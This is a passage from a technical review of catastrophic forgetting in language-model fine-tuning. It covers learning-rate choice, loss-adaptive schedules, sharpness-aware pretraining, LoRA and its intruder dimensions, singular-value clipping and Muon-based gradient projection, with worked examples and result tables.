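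Suppose a step of length $\alpha$ lowers the new-task loss by $\alpha - \alpha^2/2$ and rotates the representations by $\alpha$. A step of 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.18, so it rotates the representations by about 1.1 units per unit of loss reduction. A step of 1 lowers the loss by 0.5, so the ratio rises to 2. Large steps therefore accumulate more rotation on the way to the same loss.

Rofin and colleagues argue that the size of the weight change cannot trivially explain their result, since all the runs reached the same loss, but two models with equal losses can be at very different distances from the pretrained weights. Their measurements are also compatible with a simpler explanation, that high learning rates move the weights further. Comparing the weight distances would help to distinguish this explanation from theirs. Because they matched the runs by training loss, their results do not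 show which learning rate performs best on new examples.

### Warnings from the gradient and the loss

Before most of this work on language models, Bell and Lawrence (2021) looked for signs of forgetting in the first update on a new task. In *Behavioral experiments for understanding catastrophic forgetting*, they trained small two-layer networks on pairs of artificial image-classification tasks whose similarity they could control exactly. Later forgetting correlated strongly with the max norm of the new task's first gradient, which takes a single backward pass to compute. The correlation also held on random pairs of handwritten-digit tasks and in a larger network that classified photographs.

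Bell and Lawrence trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, where a large first gradient produces a large first step. With Adam and Muon, the length of the first step does not depend on the size of the gradient. A large gradient may still indicate that the new task conflicts with the old one, but their 2021 result does not establish this for Adam or Muon.

A more recent method uses the loss instead of the gradient. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, proved that under gradient descent the old-task loss rises in one step by at most

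$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2L,$$

where $L$ is the loss on the current batch and the constants depend on the network. The proof has two parts. First, a Taylor expansion shows that the change in any old answer's log-probability is at most a constant times $\eta$ times the length of the gradient, plus a squared term. Second, the length of the gradient is at most a constant times the gap between the predicted and correct probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality limits that gap to $\sqrt{2L}$.

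Their method, FINCH, keeps $\eta\sqrt L$ constant by setting the rate to

$$\eta = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar L + \varepsilon}},\; 0.00005\right),$$

where $\bar L$ is a running average of the batch loss and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. When the loss falls from 4 to 1, the rate doubles, unless it hits the ceiling. Training therefore starts slowly, while the model is still far from the new data, and speeds up later. An ordinary cosine schedule does the opposite after warmup.

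Prashant and colleagues tested FINCH with AdamW on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned each model separately on facts about invented authors, chemistry problems, and instruction following in Galician, a language with little pretraining text. For each of the six combinations of model and task, they averaged the change in score across four general benchmarks. These averages added up to −61.9 points with standard fine-tuning and −3.9 with FINCH, a 93 percent reduction in forgetting.

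| Model and method | New-task accuracy | Average change on old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 83.5% | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, low constant peak rate | 65.8% | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, standard | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, low constant peak rate | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, FINCH | 84.3% | −1.2 |

"Constant peak rate" means that the peak did not depend on the loss; these runs still used warmup and cosine decay. Since FINCH learned the new task about as well as standard fine-tuning, extra learning cannot explain the difference in forgetting. But the standard runs used whichever rate gave the highest new-task accuracy, without regard to forgetting. Some rate between the two in the table might have kept most of the accuracy with much less forgetting. Measuring both new-task accuracy and forgetting across the full range of rates for the ordinary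 schedule would show how much of FINCH's benefit comes from responding to the loss.

The theorem only partly explains the experimental results. In gradient descent, high-loss batches tend to produce longer steps, and FINCH compensates for this. AdamW already removes most of that difference, so in practice FINCH makes early steps shorter than late ones. The square-root rule also overstates the danger at high losses, because the bound $\sqrt{2L}$ keeps growing once the loss passes 1, even though the gap between predicted and correct probabilities cannot exceed $\sqrt2$. Prashant and colleagues present the bound as motivation for the schedule, not as proof that it is optimal.

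### Why long pretraining can make a model more fragile

The same fine-tuning learning rate can do more damage to a model that has had more pretraining. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) called this "catastrophic overtraining" in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They compared checkpoints from different points in each model's pretraining. After instruction tuning, an OLMo-1B checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Their theoretical analysis implies that the problem is worst when the old and new tasks have different requirements, and that it may then be inevitable even with regularized fine-tuning.

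One explanation is that the old-task loss becomes sharper during pretraining. As in the one-example model, gradient descent converges only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature. At a rate of 0.01, training therefore cannot settle where the curvature is above 200, but at 0.001 the limit is 2,000. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues observed that the largest curvature tends to rise during training until it hovers around this limit. Laboratories usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, which would let the model move into sharper regions.

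Rofin and colleagues tested this idea on public checkpoints from five language models. Computing the curvature of such large models takes too much computation, so they added a little random noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. Sensitivity to noise rose during pretraining in these models. Two of them, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, were trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining, followed by a phase in which the rate was lowered. Their sensitivity stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. When they fine-tuned the SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps each, forgetting jumped at the same point in pretraining.

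A direct test did not confirm that lowering the learning rate causes the fragility. Rofin and colleagues continued pretraining SmolLM3-3B for 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sensitivity was similar in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suggest that the run was too short, or that switching to different pretraining data disturbed it. Until someone runs a longer test, the evidence for this explanation is only that the fragility and the drop in learning rate coincide in time.

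The amount of data may also matter by itself. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same type of schedule for every amount of data, and its AdamW-pretrained models still became more fragile as the number of tokens grew.

### Pretraining for a flatter loss

Watts and colleagues tried three ways to make a base model less fragile. They pretrained models with 20 to 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on code, maths, instructions and music. They compared the resulting frontiers across more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs.

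The first method was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favors regions where nearby weights also have a low loss. When a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens was fine-tuned on code to the same new-task loss, its old-task loss rose by about 0.1 after SAM pretraining and 0.5 after AdamW pretraining, so SAM reduced forgetting by 80 percent. The advantage grew with the amount of pretraining data and remained when the two base models had the same pretraining loss before fine-tuning.

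The other two methods change only the pretraining schedule. Raising the peak learning rate improved the frontier even beyond the point where it began to hurt the base model. Shortening the final phase, in which the rate falls, also helped. Spending 20 percent of training on this phase gave the lowest pretraining loss, but spending 5 percent, the shortest period tested, gave the best frontier.

SAM computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Watts and colleagues therefore tried it only in the final phase, and kept much of the benefit with about 10 percent more computation. They then took OLMo-2-1B, a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the standard recipe. SAM reduced forgetting by 31 percent after fine-tuning on one maths dataset, 22 percent on another and 35 percent on general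 instructions. It gave no improvement after fine-tuning on music, and Watts and colleagues do not know why. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model scored 42.9 on their benchmarks, slightly below the standard model's 43.2.

The quadratic estimate $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$ was close to the measured old-task loss of the 60-million-parameter models at low fine-tuning learning rates and usually too high at large ones. SAM and higher pretraining learning rates both lowered the curvature along the fine-tuning correction. These results support the explanation that curvature was responsible, but the estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper bound outside these experiments.

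A developer who downloads a finished model cannot change its pretraining. If the laboratory also publishes a checkpoint from before the final drop in the learning rate, that checkpoint is worth comparing with the finished model. It is the better choice only if its lower fragility outweighs its weaker starting performance.

### Choosing the rate by a sweep

None of the bounds gives a usable learning rate, so it has to be found through trial runs. The procedure below combines practices from these studies with the frontier comparison from the first section.

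1. Measure the pretrained model on held-out examples of the new task and on a set of old tasks. Decide how much forgetting is acceptable before looking at any results.

2. Choose a range of rates for the optimizer. For full fine-tuning with AdamW, 0.000005 to 0.0001 is a reasonable start, with each rate two to three times the last. O'Neill and colleagues found the best rate near 0.00003 across nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, while Qu and colleagues' best for Llama 2-7B was 0.00001. Both selected for new-task performance alone, so the right rate may be lower if forgetting matters.

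3. Give Muon its own range. Its best rate was about a third of AdamW's in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments and five times Adam's in Qu and colleagues' maths runs. Check which shape factor the code uses before copying a rate from elsewhere. If the optimizer does not match the one used in pretraining, extend the range downward.

4. Let the low rates run long enough to learn, and save checkpoints along the way. A low rate can look worse than it is if every run has the same number of steps. More passes through the same data have a cost, however. O'Neill and colleagues found that after about two passes the loss on held-out examples got worse, quality did not improve, and the ability to follow general instructions declined.

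5. Plot the learning–forgetting frontier from all the checkpoints. If the best rate is at either end of the range, extend the range and repeat.

6. On the frontier, choose the checkpoint that learns the most within the forgetting limit. Then test a few rates close to it, and repeat the best with different random seeds, since small differences between runs may be noise.

The choice of learning rate depends on whether limiting forgetting or learning the new task matters more. For their low-rate baseline, Prashant and colleagues used the largest rate that kept average forgetting under 2 points. Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest rate that does not compromise new-task performance. In the invented sweep from the first section, a developer using method B would choose the middle rate to keep forgetting within a limit of 0.10. A developer unwilling to give up any new-task performance would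 choose the high rate, which causes more than four times as much forgetting. When the two results differ this much, no single rate satisfies both aims, and the developer needs another way to limit forgetting.

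## Restricting the update with low-rank adapters, clipping and projection

Besides lowering the learning rate, a developer can restrict the weight changes that fine-tuning can make. LoRA limits the rank of the change, clipping limits its singular values, and projection blocks movement in directions that seem important to the old task.

### Low rank does not limit size

LoRA does not limit the size of its correction, $\Delta = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. Doubling both $B$ and $A$ quadruples $\Delta$, and even a rank-one $\Delta$ can have any spectral norm. The max norm of $\Delta$ is bounded only by $\alpha\|B\|_{\max}\|A\|_{\max}$, which grows with the largest entries of $B$ and $A$.

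For a given Frobenius norm, a low rank even forces the spectral norm up:

$$\|\Delta\|_2 \ge \frac{\|\Delta\|_F}{\sqrt r}.$$

A 4096×4096 correction with Frobenius norm 1 can have a spectral norm as low as 0.016, if all its singular values are equal. A rank-8 correction with the same Frobenius norm has a spectral norm of at least 0.35.

Adapters do grow in practice. Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, trained ordinary LoRA adapters on commonsense questions and measured spectral norms of 13.2 for LLaMA-7B and 21.5 for Llama 2-7B. By comparison, the learning rates in the previous section's full Muon run on maths capped the spectral norm at about 1.0.

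In the one-example model, limiting the rank has no effect. SignGD and Muon both reach rank-one corrections, which LoRA can represent exactly even at its lowest rank, and forgetting is then the same as in full fine-tuning.

LoRA's correction has no effect on an old input $x$ if $Ax = 0$. With 4,096 input dimensions and rank 8, the inputs that satisfy this condition form a subspace of at least 4,088 dimensions. But training adjusts $A$ to respond to the new inputs, so old inputs that overlap with them will usually have $Ax \neq 0$.

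### The optimizer gap in a fixed subspace

Qu and colleagues wanted a model in which LoRA does restrict the optimizers. They therefore froze $A$ at a fixed value and trained only $B$, starting from zero. The correction is then $BA$ (without the scaling constant), and the new-task loss becomes

$$\tfrac12\|Bu - r_0\|_2^2, \qquad u = Az.$$

This is the one-example problem again, with the shorter vector $u$ in place of the new input $z$. As long as $u$ is not zero, the two optimizers converge to

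$$B_{\text{SignGD}} = \frac{r_0\,\mathrm{sign}(u)^\top}{\|u\|_1}, \qquad B_{\text{Muon}} = \frac{r_0\,u^\top}{\|u\|_2^2}.$$

The mismatch inflation factors also have the same form as before, with $u$ in place of $z$. Since $u$ has only $r$ entries, an exact fit with Muon needs at most $r$ times the smallest possible max norm, and an exact fit with SignGD needs at most $\sqrt r$ times the smallest possible spectral norm. At rank one, both factors equal one and the optimizers agree. If $A$ is the identity matrix, the formulas reduce to those for full fine-tuning.

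Lara Benitez's inequality gives a tighter bound for Muon, $(1+\sqrt r)/2$. At rank 8, the worst-case factor is 1.9 for Muon and 2.8 for SignGD, compared with 32.5 and 64 for full fine-tuning with 4,096 inputs.

These limits apply to the norms of $B$, while the bounds on old-task loss depend on the norms of $BA$. They also limit only the ratio between the two optimizers, so both corrections can still be large. In the running example, $z = (2,1,1)$ and $r_0 = (3,4)$. Suppose a rank-2 adapter can use only the first two inputs, and a rank-1 adapter only the first.

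| Adapter | Optimizer | Max norm of correction | Spectral norm | Damage on old input (1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full fine-tuning) | SignGD | 1 | 2.17 | 0.78 |
| None (full fine-tuning) | Muon | 1.33 | 2.04 | 0 |
| Rank 2 | SignGD | 1.33 | 2.36 | 0 |
| Rank 2 | Muon | 1.6 | 2.24 | 0.5 |
| Rank 1 | Either | 2 | 2.5 | 3.13 |

As the rank falls, the optimizers' corrections become more alike, but both norms rise. Restricting the update cannot lower the smallest norm needed to fit the new example, because it only removes possible updates. At rank one, the optimizer no longer matters, and the damage on this old input is four times what SignGD causes in full fine-tuning. The fixed-subspace model therefore explains why a mismatched optimizer might matter less under LoRA, but it gives no reason to expect less forgetting.

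### How far LoRA closes the gap in practice

Qu and colleagues repeated their WikiText-2 comparison with LoRA at rank 8. The table again shows perplexity after fine-tuning, divided by perplexity before it.

| Method | Adam-pretrained model | Muon-pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Full, Adam | 0.710 | 0.739 |
| Full, Muon | 0.719 | 0.716 |
| LoRA, Adam | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.723 | 0.719 |

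On the Muon-pretrained model, LoRA shrinks the gap between the optimizers from 0.023 to 0.014, a reduction of 39 percent. On the Adam-pretrained model, it shrinks from 0.009 to 0.002, or 78 percent. (The raw perplexities, which suffer less from rounding, give 72 percent.)

The larger reduction in the gap, on the Adam-pretrained model, is less useful because it came from LoRA worsening Adam's result more than Muon's. Both LoRA runs on that model did worse than both full fine-tuning runs. LoRA improved a mismatched run only on the Muon-pretrained model, where Adam's ratio fell from 0.739 to 0.733.

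The public models show a similar trade-off. In the next table, a positive lead means Adam scored higher than Muon. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Adam's lead, full fine-tuning | Adam's lead, LoRA | Change in Adam's score with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, language understanding | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama 2-7B, maths | 4.3 | 0.1 | −2.0 |
| Llama 2-7B, code | 1.2 | −1.6 | −7.7 |
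| Llama 2-7B, commonsense reasoning | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| CLIP, image classification | 0.5 | −0.3 | −2.4 |

Pooling all the individual tasks, Qu and colleagues estimate that LoRA reduced Adam's lead over Muon by 0.7 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.4 to 1.0. LoRA thus makes Muon a reasonable substitute for Adam on Adam-pretrained models. Compared with full fine-tuning with Adam, however, LoRA does not improve new-task performance on most of these tasks, and it makes performance on code much worse.

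LoRA also narrowed the difference in forgetting between the optimizers, from 1.4 to 0.8 points. After maths training, average accuracy on the five sets of commonsense and science questions was 56.8 percent with Adam and 55.4 percent with Muon under full fine-tuning, compared with 57.7 and 56.9 percent under LoRA. With Adam, LoRA avoided only 0.9 of the 6.7 points lost in full fine-tuning, and it learned less maths. With Muon, LoRA scored 2.2 points higher than full fine-tuning on maths and 1.5 points higher on the old questions.

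The results differed between tests, which the averages don't show. On HellaSwag, LoRA kept 1.9 points more than full fine-tuning when both used Adam, and 3.7 more when both used Muon. On the easier science questions, where forgetting was greatest, LoRA did slightly worse than full fine-tuning with either optimizer.

Qu and colleagues attribute LoRA's benefit to smaller updates, but they report weight distances only relative to Adam's under the same training method, so their figures don't show whether LoRA moved the weights less than full fine-tuning did. In their LoRA runs on maths, Muon moved the weights 17 percent less than Adam did but still caused more forgetting.

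### The effect of rank

If LoRA helps by keeping the update far from full rank, its benefit should shrink as the rank rises. Qu and colleagues varied the rank from 2 to 512 on Llama 2-7B and chose the best learning rate for each rank. On maths, Muon matched or beat Adam at low and moderate ranks, but at high ranks Muon's scores declined while Adam's kept improving. On code, where the two optimizers differed less under full fine-tuning, they stayed comparable at every rank.

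Qu and colleagues then measured forgetting at different ranks with the learning rate held fixed. With Adam, forgetting rose steadily with rank. With Muon, it fell at first, and was nearly the same as with Adam at ranks 32 to 64. At higher ranks, forgetting rose rapidly with both optimizers, and faster with Muon. They suggest that a very small adapter has too little capacity to learn the new task without disturbing old knowledge.

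Part of the rise at high ranks probably comes from the fixed learning rate. A higher-rank adapter has more weights, so at the same learning rate each SignGD or Muon step on $B$ has a Frobenius norm proportional to $\sqrt r$. The step at rank 512 is therefore 16 times as long as at rank 2. When Qu and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each rank, the best one on maths fell from 0.001 to 0.00007 for Adam and from 0.0007 to 0.00007 for Muon. Lowering the learning rate in this way might greatly reduce the extra forgetting at high ranks.

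### Whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning

The belief that LoRA protects old abilities comes in large part from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024), which compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, each at the learning rate that worked best for it on the new task. LoRA scored lower on the new task and higher on the old ones.

Liu and colleagues reproduced this result and then reversed it by lowering the learning rates. They trained Llama 2-7B on maths using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, with four learning rates per method. At the rate that gave each method its best maths score, LoRA learned less and forgot less, as in the 2024 paper. At lower rates, full fine-tuning tended to learn more and forget less than LoRA.

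They also compared the frontiers and found that for every LoRA checkpoint, some checkpoint from full fine-tuning with AdamW was better on one measure and at least as good on the other. Full fine-tuning with AdamW also ranked above LoRA in their GPT-2 models, where they tested LoRA at ranks 4 to 128. Higher ranks generally had better frontiers than lower ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if low rank were the source of protection.

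The two findings are compatible because they apply to different ways of choosing the learning rate. If a developer always picks the rate with the best new-task score, the model will probably forget less with LoRA. A developer willing to accept a slightly lower score can get a better result from full fine-tuning at a reduced rate. Differences in learning rate can easily make a comparison misleading. In one of Liu and colleagues' own comparisons, which used the best rates for maths, LoRA caused more forgetting at rank 64 than at rank 256. This happened because training at rank 256 failed at the highest rate, so its best run used a lower one.

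Liu and colleagues list LoRA settings only for maths, so the ranking may not hold for other tasks. The ranking also assumes a matched optimizer. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on maths with Muon, a mismatched optimizer, LoRA learned more and forgot less than full fine-tuning, although they compared the methods at one learning rate each.

To explain their result theoretically, Liu and colleagues argue that an adapter generally cannot represent the least harmful correction. For a Muon-pretrained model, for instance, a step in the native norm uses all singular directions equally, but a rank-8 correction can use only eight. The argument applies only when the training data is varied, because with a single new example the ideal correction has rank one and LoRA can represent it.

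These frontiers leave out LoRA's memory savings, which may decide the matter for someone with limited hardware.

### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach similar scores while changing the weights in different ways. In 2024 Reece Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular directions of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. After LoRA, some of the directions with the largest singular values were nearly perpendicular to every singular direction of the pretrained matrix. They called these intruder dimensions and did not find them after full fine-tuning. When they reduced the singular values of these dimensions after training, the model predicted pretraining text better and lost little performance on the new task. This suggests that intruder dimensions cause part of LoRA's forgetting.

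A standard result from random-matrix theory indicates when an intruder should appear. Suppose the entries of an $n\times n$ pretrained matrix are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Its singular values then range from about zero to $2s\sqrt n$. Now add a rank-one correction in a random direction, with spectral norm $\tau$. If $\tau$ is below $s\sqrt n$, the correction disappears among the existing singular values, and no leading direction points toward it. Above that threshold, one singular value separates from the rest, at

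$$\tau + \frac{s^2n}{\tau},$$

and the squared cosine between its direction and that of the correction is $1 - s^2n/\tau^2$.

For a 4096×4096 matrix with entries of typical size 0.02, the pretrained singular values reach about 2.56, and the threshold for a correction to create an intruder is 1.28. A rank-one correction with spectral norm 2.56 creates an intruder with a singular value of 3.2, and the squared cosine between the intruder's singular vector and the correction's is 0.75. If full fine-tuning spread a correction of the same Frobenius norm evenly over all 4,096 directions, each of its singular values would be only 0.04, far below the threshold.

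The threshold is a rough guide because trained weights are not random and often have a few singular values well above the rest, and because a correction can strengthen a direction that already exists. It still shows why concentrating a correction in a few directions matters, and it suggests keeping the adapter's singular values small compared with those of the pretrained matrix.

### Clipping the singular values

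SCLoRA, the method that Wi and Park propose, applies such a limit during training. It writes the correction in the form of a singular value decomposition,

$$W = W_0 + U\Sigma V^\top,$$

where $U$ and $V$ have $r$ columns each and $\Sigma$ holds $r$ trainable values $s_1,\dots,s_r$ on its diagonal. Training then works as follows:

1. Before training, decompose each pretrained matrix once and set a cap $\bar\sigma$ at a chosen quantile $q$ of its singular values. A small $q$ gives a loose cap near the largest singular value, and a large $q$ gives a tight one.
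2. At each step, replace any $s_i$ below zero with zero and any $s_i$ above $\bar\sigma$ with $\bar\sigma$.
3. Update $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ using the gradient of the new-task loss. For $U$ and $V$, add the gradient of a penalty that keeps their columns perpendicular and of length one.

If the columns stay exactly orthonormal, the spectral norm of the correction is at most $\bar\sigma$, so the old-task loss in the one-layer model is at most $\tfrac12\bar\sigma^2\|x\|_2^2$. Low rank also helps, because with only $r$ singular values of at most $\bar\sigma$, the correction has a Frobenius norm of at most $\bar\sigma\sqrt r$, and the curvature bound for whole networks depends on that norm. SCLoRA needs no old-task data because it computes the cap from the pretrained weights alone.

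The next table compares SCLoRA with ordinary LoRA. For RoBERTa, a small language model that learns to fill in missing words, the old-task figure is accuracy on a corpus of books, which was 61.6 percent before fine-tuning. For the two larger models, it is perplexity on another collection of books, which was 6.7 and 6.6 before fine-tuning.

| Model and new task | Method | Spectral norm | New-task accuracy | Old-task result |
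|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, spotting paraphrases | LoRA | 3.39 | 89.1% | 3.8% accuracy |
| RoBERTa, spotting paraphrases | SCLoRA | 0.94 | 90.3% | 32.0% accuracy |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | LoRA | 12.12 | 94.8% | 32.4% accuracy |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | SCLoRA | 0.45 | 95.4% | 51.3% accuracy |
| LLaMA-7B, commonsense | LoRA | 13.16 | 74.7% | 8.69 perplexity |
| LLaMA-7B, commonsense | SCLoRA | 5.09 | 79.4% | 7.79 perplexity |
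| Llama 2-7B, commonsense | LoRA | 21.46 | 77.6% | 11.36 perplexity |
| Llama 2-7B, commonsense | SCLoRA | 8.70 | 81.0% | 8.29 perplexity |

SCLoRA learned more and forgot less than LoRA in all four comparisons. On Llama 2-7B, the old-task loss rose by 0.54 with LoRA and 0.23 with SCLoRA, so clipping reduced forgetting by 58 percent. Clipping also cut the spectral norm by 59 percent. Forgetting would have fallen by 84 percent if it had scaled with the square of the norm, as the bound does.

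However, the norm predicts forgetting poorly across tasks. With LoRA, the sentiment adapter had more than three times the norm of the paraphrase adapter but caused much less forgetting. The paraphrase result may be unusual. When Wi and Park trained RoBERTa with LoRA on four tasks in a row, ending with paraphrases, accuracy on the book corpus was still 33.4 percent. Paraphrase training alone had reduced it to 3.8 percent, so the size of the loss seems to depend heavily on the details of a run. With SCLoRA, accuracy after the same four tasks was 45.1 percent.

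Wi and Park did not compare frontiers over a range of learning rates. Given Liu and colleagues' findings, LoRA at a lower rate might have narrowed the gap.

The theorem that Wi and Park offer in support of clipping does not justify it, because it only bounds the estimated damage from below, by a multiple of the correction's Frobenius norm (the correct derivation has the norm squared). Large corrections must therefore do some damage, but the bound does not rule out severe damage from small ones. The multiplier is the smallest curvature in any direction, which is also likely to be close to zero in a large network. The upper bounds from the earlier sections are a better argument for capping the correction's size.

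The spectral norm can also exceed the cap $\bar\sigma$, because the penalty only encourages the columns of $U$ and $V$ to have length one, and they can grow longer. Without the penalty, accuracy on the book corpus after paraphrase training was 28.3 percent instead of 32.0. In the random-matrix example above, the median singular value is about 1.03. The LLaMA adapters, with caps at or below the median, reached spectral norms of 5.09 and 8.70. Either those models' matrices have much larger singular values than the example, or the adapters exceeded their caps.

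On RoBERTa, old-task accuracy was poor at $q = 0.1$ but stable from about $q = 0.3$ upward, where the cap is tighter, while new-task accuracy changed little. In the random-matrix example, the cap falls below the intruder threshold when $q$ is above about 0.39. The similarity between these two values of $q$ is consistent with the idea that clipping works by preventing intruders, though it may be a coincidence.

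SCLoRA trains only $r$ more parameters per matrix than LoRA. Training took about a fifth longer on RoBERTa, mainly because of the penalty, and about 4 percent longer on the 7-billion-parameter models.

### Projecting away from protected directions

A cap limits only the size of a correction, although corrections of equal size can do very different damage. Gradient projection restricts the direction instead. The user picks matrices $C_1, \dots, C_k$ that represent changes to avoid, and each step $S$ must satisfy $\langle C_i, S\rangle = 0$. If $C_i$ is the gradient of an old example's loss, this constraint removes the first-order change in that loss but not the second-order damage.

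Under plain gradient descent, it is enough to subtract from the gradient its component along the protected directions. This does not work with Muon, because equalizing the singular values can bring the protected component back. Take the gradient from the first section, with rows $(1, 5)$ and $(7, 5)$, and protect the top-left weight. Setting that entry of the gradient to zero and applying idealized Muon gives the direction

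$$\frac{1}{13}\begin{pmatrix} -5 & 12 \\ 12 & 5 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} -0.38 & 0.92 \\ 0.92 & 0.38 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The protected weight moves by 0.38 times the learning rate. Without any projection, it would have moved by 0.32.

Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Muon-OGD*, build the constraint into the optimization problem that defines Muon:

$$\min_S\; \langle G, S\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|S\|_2 \le \eta, \qquad \langle C_i, S\rangle = 0 \text{ for all } i.$$

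The solution has the form of an ordinary Muon step, but for a corrected gradient $H = G + \sum_i \lambda_iC_i$. The multipliers $\lambda_i$ are the numbers that minimize the sum of the singular values of $H$. In the example, adding 4 to the top-left entry gives $H$ the rows $(5,5)$ and $(7,5)$, and the Muon direction becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The protected weight no longer changes. To first order, the new-task loss falls by 12 per unit of spectral norm, compared with 12.6 for unrestricted Muon, so in this case protecting the weight reduces progress on the new task by about 5 percent.

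There is no general formula for the multipliers, so Muon-OGD approximates them at every training step:

1. Add the new gradient to the momentum matrix $G$.
2. Start from the multipliers of the previous step and form $H$.
3. Approximate the Muon direction of $H$ with the Newton–Schulz iteration and measure how far it still moves along each $C_i$. Adjust each $\lambda_i$ in proportion, to push that movement toward zero.
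4. After one or two such adjustments, form $H$ again and take a Muon step.

With so few adjustments, the constraint holds only approximately. In the example, if the adjustment rate is 5 and the multiplier starts at zero, the movement of the protected weight falls from 0.32 to 0.20 after one adjustment and to 0.12 after two. Reusing the multipliers lets the method satisfy the constraint more closely over many steps, as long as the gradients do not change too quickly.

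In their experiments, Lu and colleagues protect the leading singular directions of the pretrained matrix. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are its top $k$ output and input singular directions, the constraint is $U^\top S V = 0$. This version needs no old-task data, but it relies on the same assumption as Nayak and colleagues' method, that the old task is sensitive to changes along directions with large singular values.

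The constraint stops a leading input direction from changing the leading outputs, but not the other outputs. In the 2×2 example, the old input $(1, 0)$ no longer affects the first output, but its second output still moves by the full learning rate $\eta$. More generally, when $H$ is a square matrix of full rank, an exact Muon-OGD step scales all lengths by $\eta$, so it moves the output for every old input $x$ by $\eta\|x\|_2$, just as an ordinary Muon step does. In the one-layer model, where all outputs count equally, the projection therefore does not reduce the damage of such a step. It can help only if the leading outputs matter more to the old task, or if it changes how the steps add up over a run. Protecting an input direction $v$ completely would require $Sv = 0$.

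Muon-OGD limits the spectral norm of each step, but the norm of the whole correction can still grow to the sum of the learning rates. The projection is meant to lower the curvature along the correction, which Cosentino's restricted curvature measures.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on sequences of tasks. The table shows average accuracy over all the tasks at the end of each sequence. O-LoRA gives each task its own low-rank adapter and keeps the adapters perpendicular to each other. Training on all the tasks at once, called joint training, serves as a reference.

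| Model and tasks | Ordinary fine-tuning | O-LoRA | Nayak and colleagues' method | Muon-OGD | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, 5 tasks | 28.5 | 75.8 | 75.9 | 78.9 | 80.0 |
| T5-Large, 15 tasks | 7.4 | 69.6 | 71.3 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat, 8 tasks | 23.0 | 41.3 | 48.4 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, code, then maths, then medicine | 36.6 | 34.8 | 40.9 | 43.8 | – |

Muon-OGD had the highest average of the sequential methods each time, although its lead on the 15 tasks was smaller than the variation between its runs. On the Llama tasks, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 4.7 points after the model had learned them with Muon-OGD, compared with 7.1 points with Nayak and colleagues' method.

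How well Muon-OGD preserved code performance varied with the model. With Muon-OGD, Qwen2.5-3B scored 32.9 percent on code right after learning it and again after training on maths and medicine. With ordinary fine-tuning, its score dropped from 31.1 to 19.1. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the score fell from 18.4 to 14.9 with Muon-OGD and ended at 15.0 with ordinary fine-tuning.

These comparisons leave out plain Muon, so they do not separate the effect of the projection from that of the optimizer. They measure how well a model retains earlier fine-tuning tasks, so a developer who wants to preserve a base model's general abilities would also need to measure the loss on pretraining text.

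In principle, Muon-OGD adds only modest work per step. With one or two adjustments, it runs the Newton–Schulz iteration two or three times where Muon runs it once, and it stores $k$ input and $k$ output directions for each protected matrix. It is still full fine-tuning, so it lacks LoRA's memory savings. Whether it needs old data depends on the version. For Qwen2.5-7B, Lu and colleagues added gradient replay, which uses gradients from earlier tasks, so a developer without any old examples could not reproduce that setup. Its final average was 49.6 percent, compared with 47.2 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

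## Checking for forgetting, and cases that update size does not explain

Checking for forgetting requires the weights from before and after fine-tuning and some text that represents the old task. The change in loss on that text measures how much the model forgot, and measurements of the weight update help locate the damage.

### Old-task loss before and after

To measure forgetting, one can compare the model's average loss on the same held-out text before and after fine-tuning. It helps to do this separately for each kind of old material that matters, because the damage is often uneven. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) reports that training the open 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on maths lowered its score by about 1 point on a test of predicting a passage's last word and by more than 5 on HellaSwag.

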